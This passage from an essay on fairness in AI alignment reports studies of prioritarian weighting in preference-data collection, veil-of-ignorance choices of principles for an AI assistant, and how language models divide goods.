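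Each person's "utility" in this study is a score of up to 100% for how accurately the training data represents their preferences. The method uses other AI models to estimate where the predictions are wrong, then repeatedly selects the comparison that would most increase a weighted total of these scores. To calculate the total, the method adds 0.5 to each score and then applies the power family, so γ = 0 maximises the plain average. Developers can also give extra weight to a group that is especially important to their product.

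The researchers tested the method mainly on synthetic user profiles and preferences. The next table shows the scores for one collection of profiles, labelled Africa, when the method could obtain true answers for 20% of comparisons. The chosen group is a random tenth of the profiles.

| Training data | All profiles | Worst-served tenth | Chosen group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI predictions only | 81.9% | 77.1% | 81.0% |
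| 20% true answers, γ = 0 | 90.4% | 87.5% | 90.4% |
| 20% true answers, γ = 6, double weight for the chosen group | 90.2% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Better data helped everyone, but giving priority to the badly served made little difference. Across the four main collections, with no group chosen, raising γ from 0 to 6 improved the score of the worst-served tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points. This is partly because the starting scores were close together. Even at γ = 6, a profile at 77.1% gets only 1.25 times the weight of one at 81.9%. A high γ also produced modest weights in the Dutch health survey.

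Doubling the weight of the chosen group had a much larger effect. At γ = 0, it raised that group's score by 9 to 10 points and directed over a third of the budget to about a tenth of the profiles, leaving less for the others. Raising γ to 6 then returned some of the budget to the worst-served tenth, whose score rose by 1.2 to 1.5 points. Favouring a chosen group can therefore conflict with giving priority to the badly served, since the favoured group may already be well served.

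Ding and colleagues next trained language models on the data. With γ = 6 and double weight for the chosen group, true answers to 20% of comparisons improved average prediction 75% to 86% as much as true answers to all of them would have. The choice of weights mattered less than finding the mistaken predictions. In the two collections where the researchers varied the weights, that choice changed each measure of the trained models by at most 0.13 points on familiar profiles, while the method's advantage over collecting answers at random was at least 0.37 points.

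Thirteen people also ranked responses from four of the trained models without knowing which model had produced them. The method's responses had an average rank of 2.30, compared with 2.31 for a model trained on true answers throughout and 2.75 for one trained on randomly collected answers. The model trained on true answers came first more often, in 38% of rankings compared with 27% for the method. The raters judged how well each response suited an artificial profile, so the experiment doesn't show whether any real user would be better off.

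### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Developers could also ask people which distributive rule a system should follow. Laura Weidinger and colleagues (2023) did this in five studies with 2,508 participants, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice*. In one version, participants played a game in which each member of a group gathers wood from their own field, and some fields have many trees while others have few. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should follow the principle of concentrating on the dense fields, which would maximise the group's total harvest, or that of helping the players with the fewest trees.

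Some participants knew which field they would have, while others chose behind a veil of ignorance. Those behind the veil were more likely to choose to help the worst off. They also mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice, and were more likely to stand by it after learning their own position. Neither participants' attitudes to risk nor their politics adequately explained the difference.

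These results look more favourable to Rawls than Frohlich and Oppenheimer's, but the participants had different options. Weidinger and colleagues offered only two principles, maximising the total and helping the worst off. Most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose a guaranteed floor, and without that option a prioritarian, a sufficientarian and a follower of maximin might all have chosen the same principle. The assistant also distributed help with gathering wood, and people's choices about that may be a poor guide to what they would want for health care or for whole lives.

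Language models may also favour some distributions when nobody gives them a rule. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), Hadi Hosseini and Samarth Khanna asked several models to divide goods between people, and compared their allocations with human choices and with standards of fairness that included maximin. The models' allocations often differed from those that people preferred, and the models failed to use money to even out unequal shares. Some did much better when they could select from a list of allocations instead of producing their own. These models are now several generations old, so the results may no longer hold. The list's effect resembles a finding from the surveys of human opinion, in which the priority people gave to the worse off depended heavily on how researchers asked the question.
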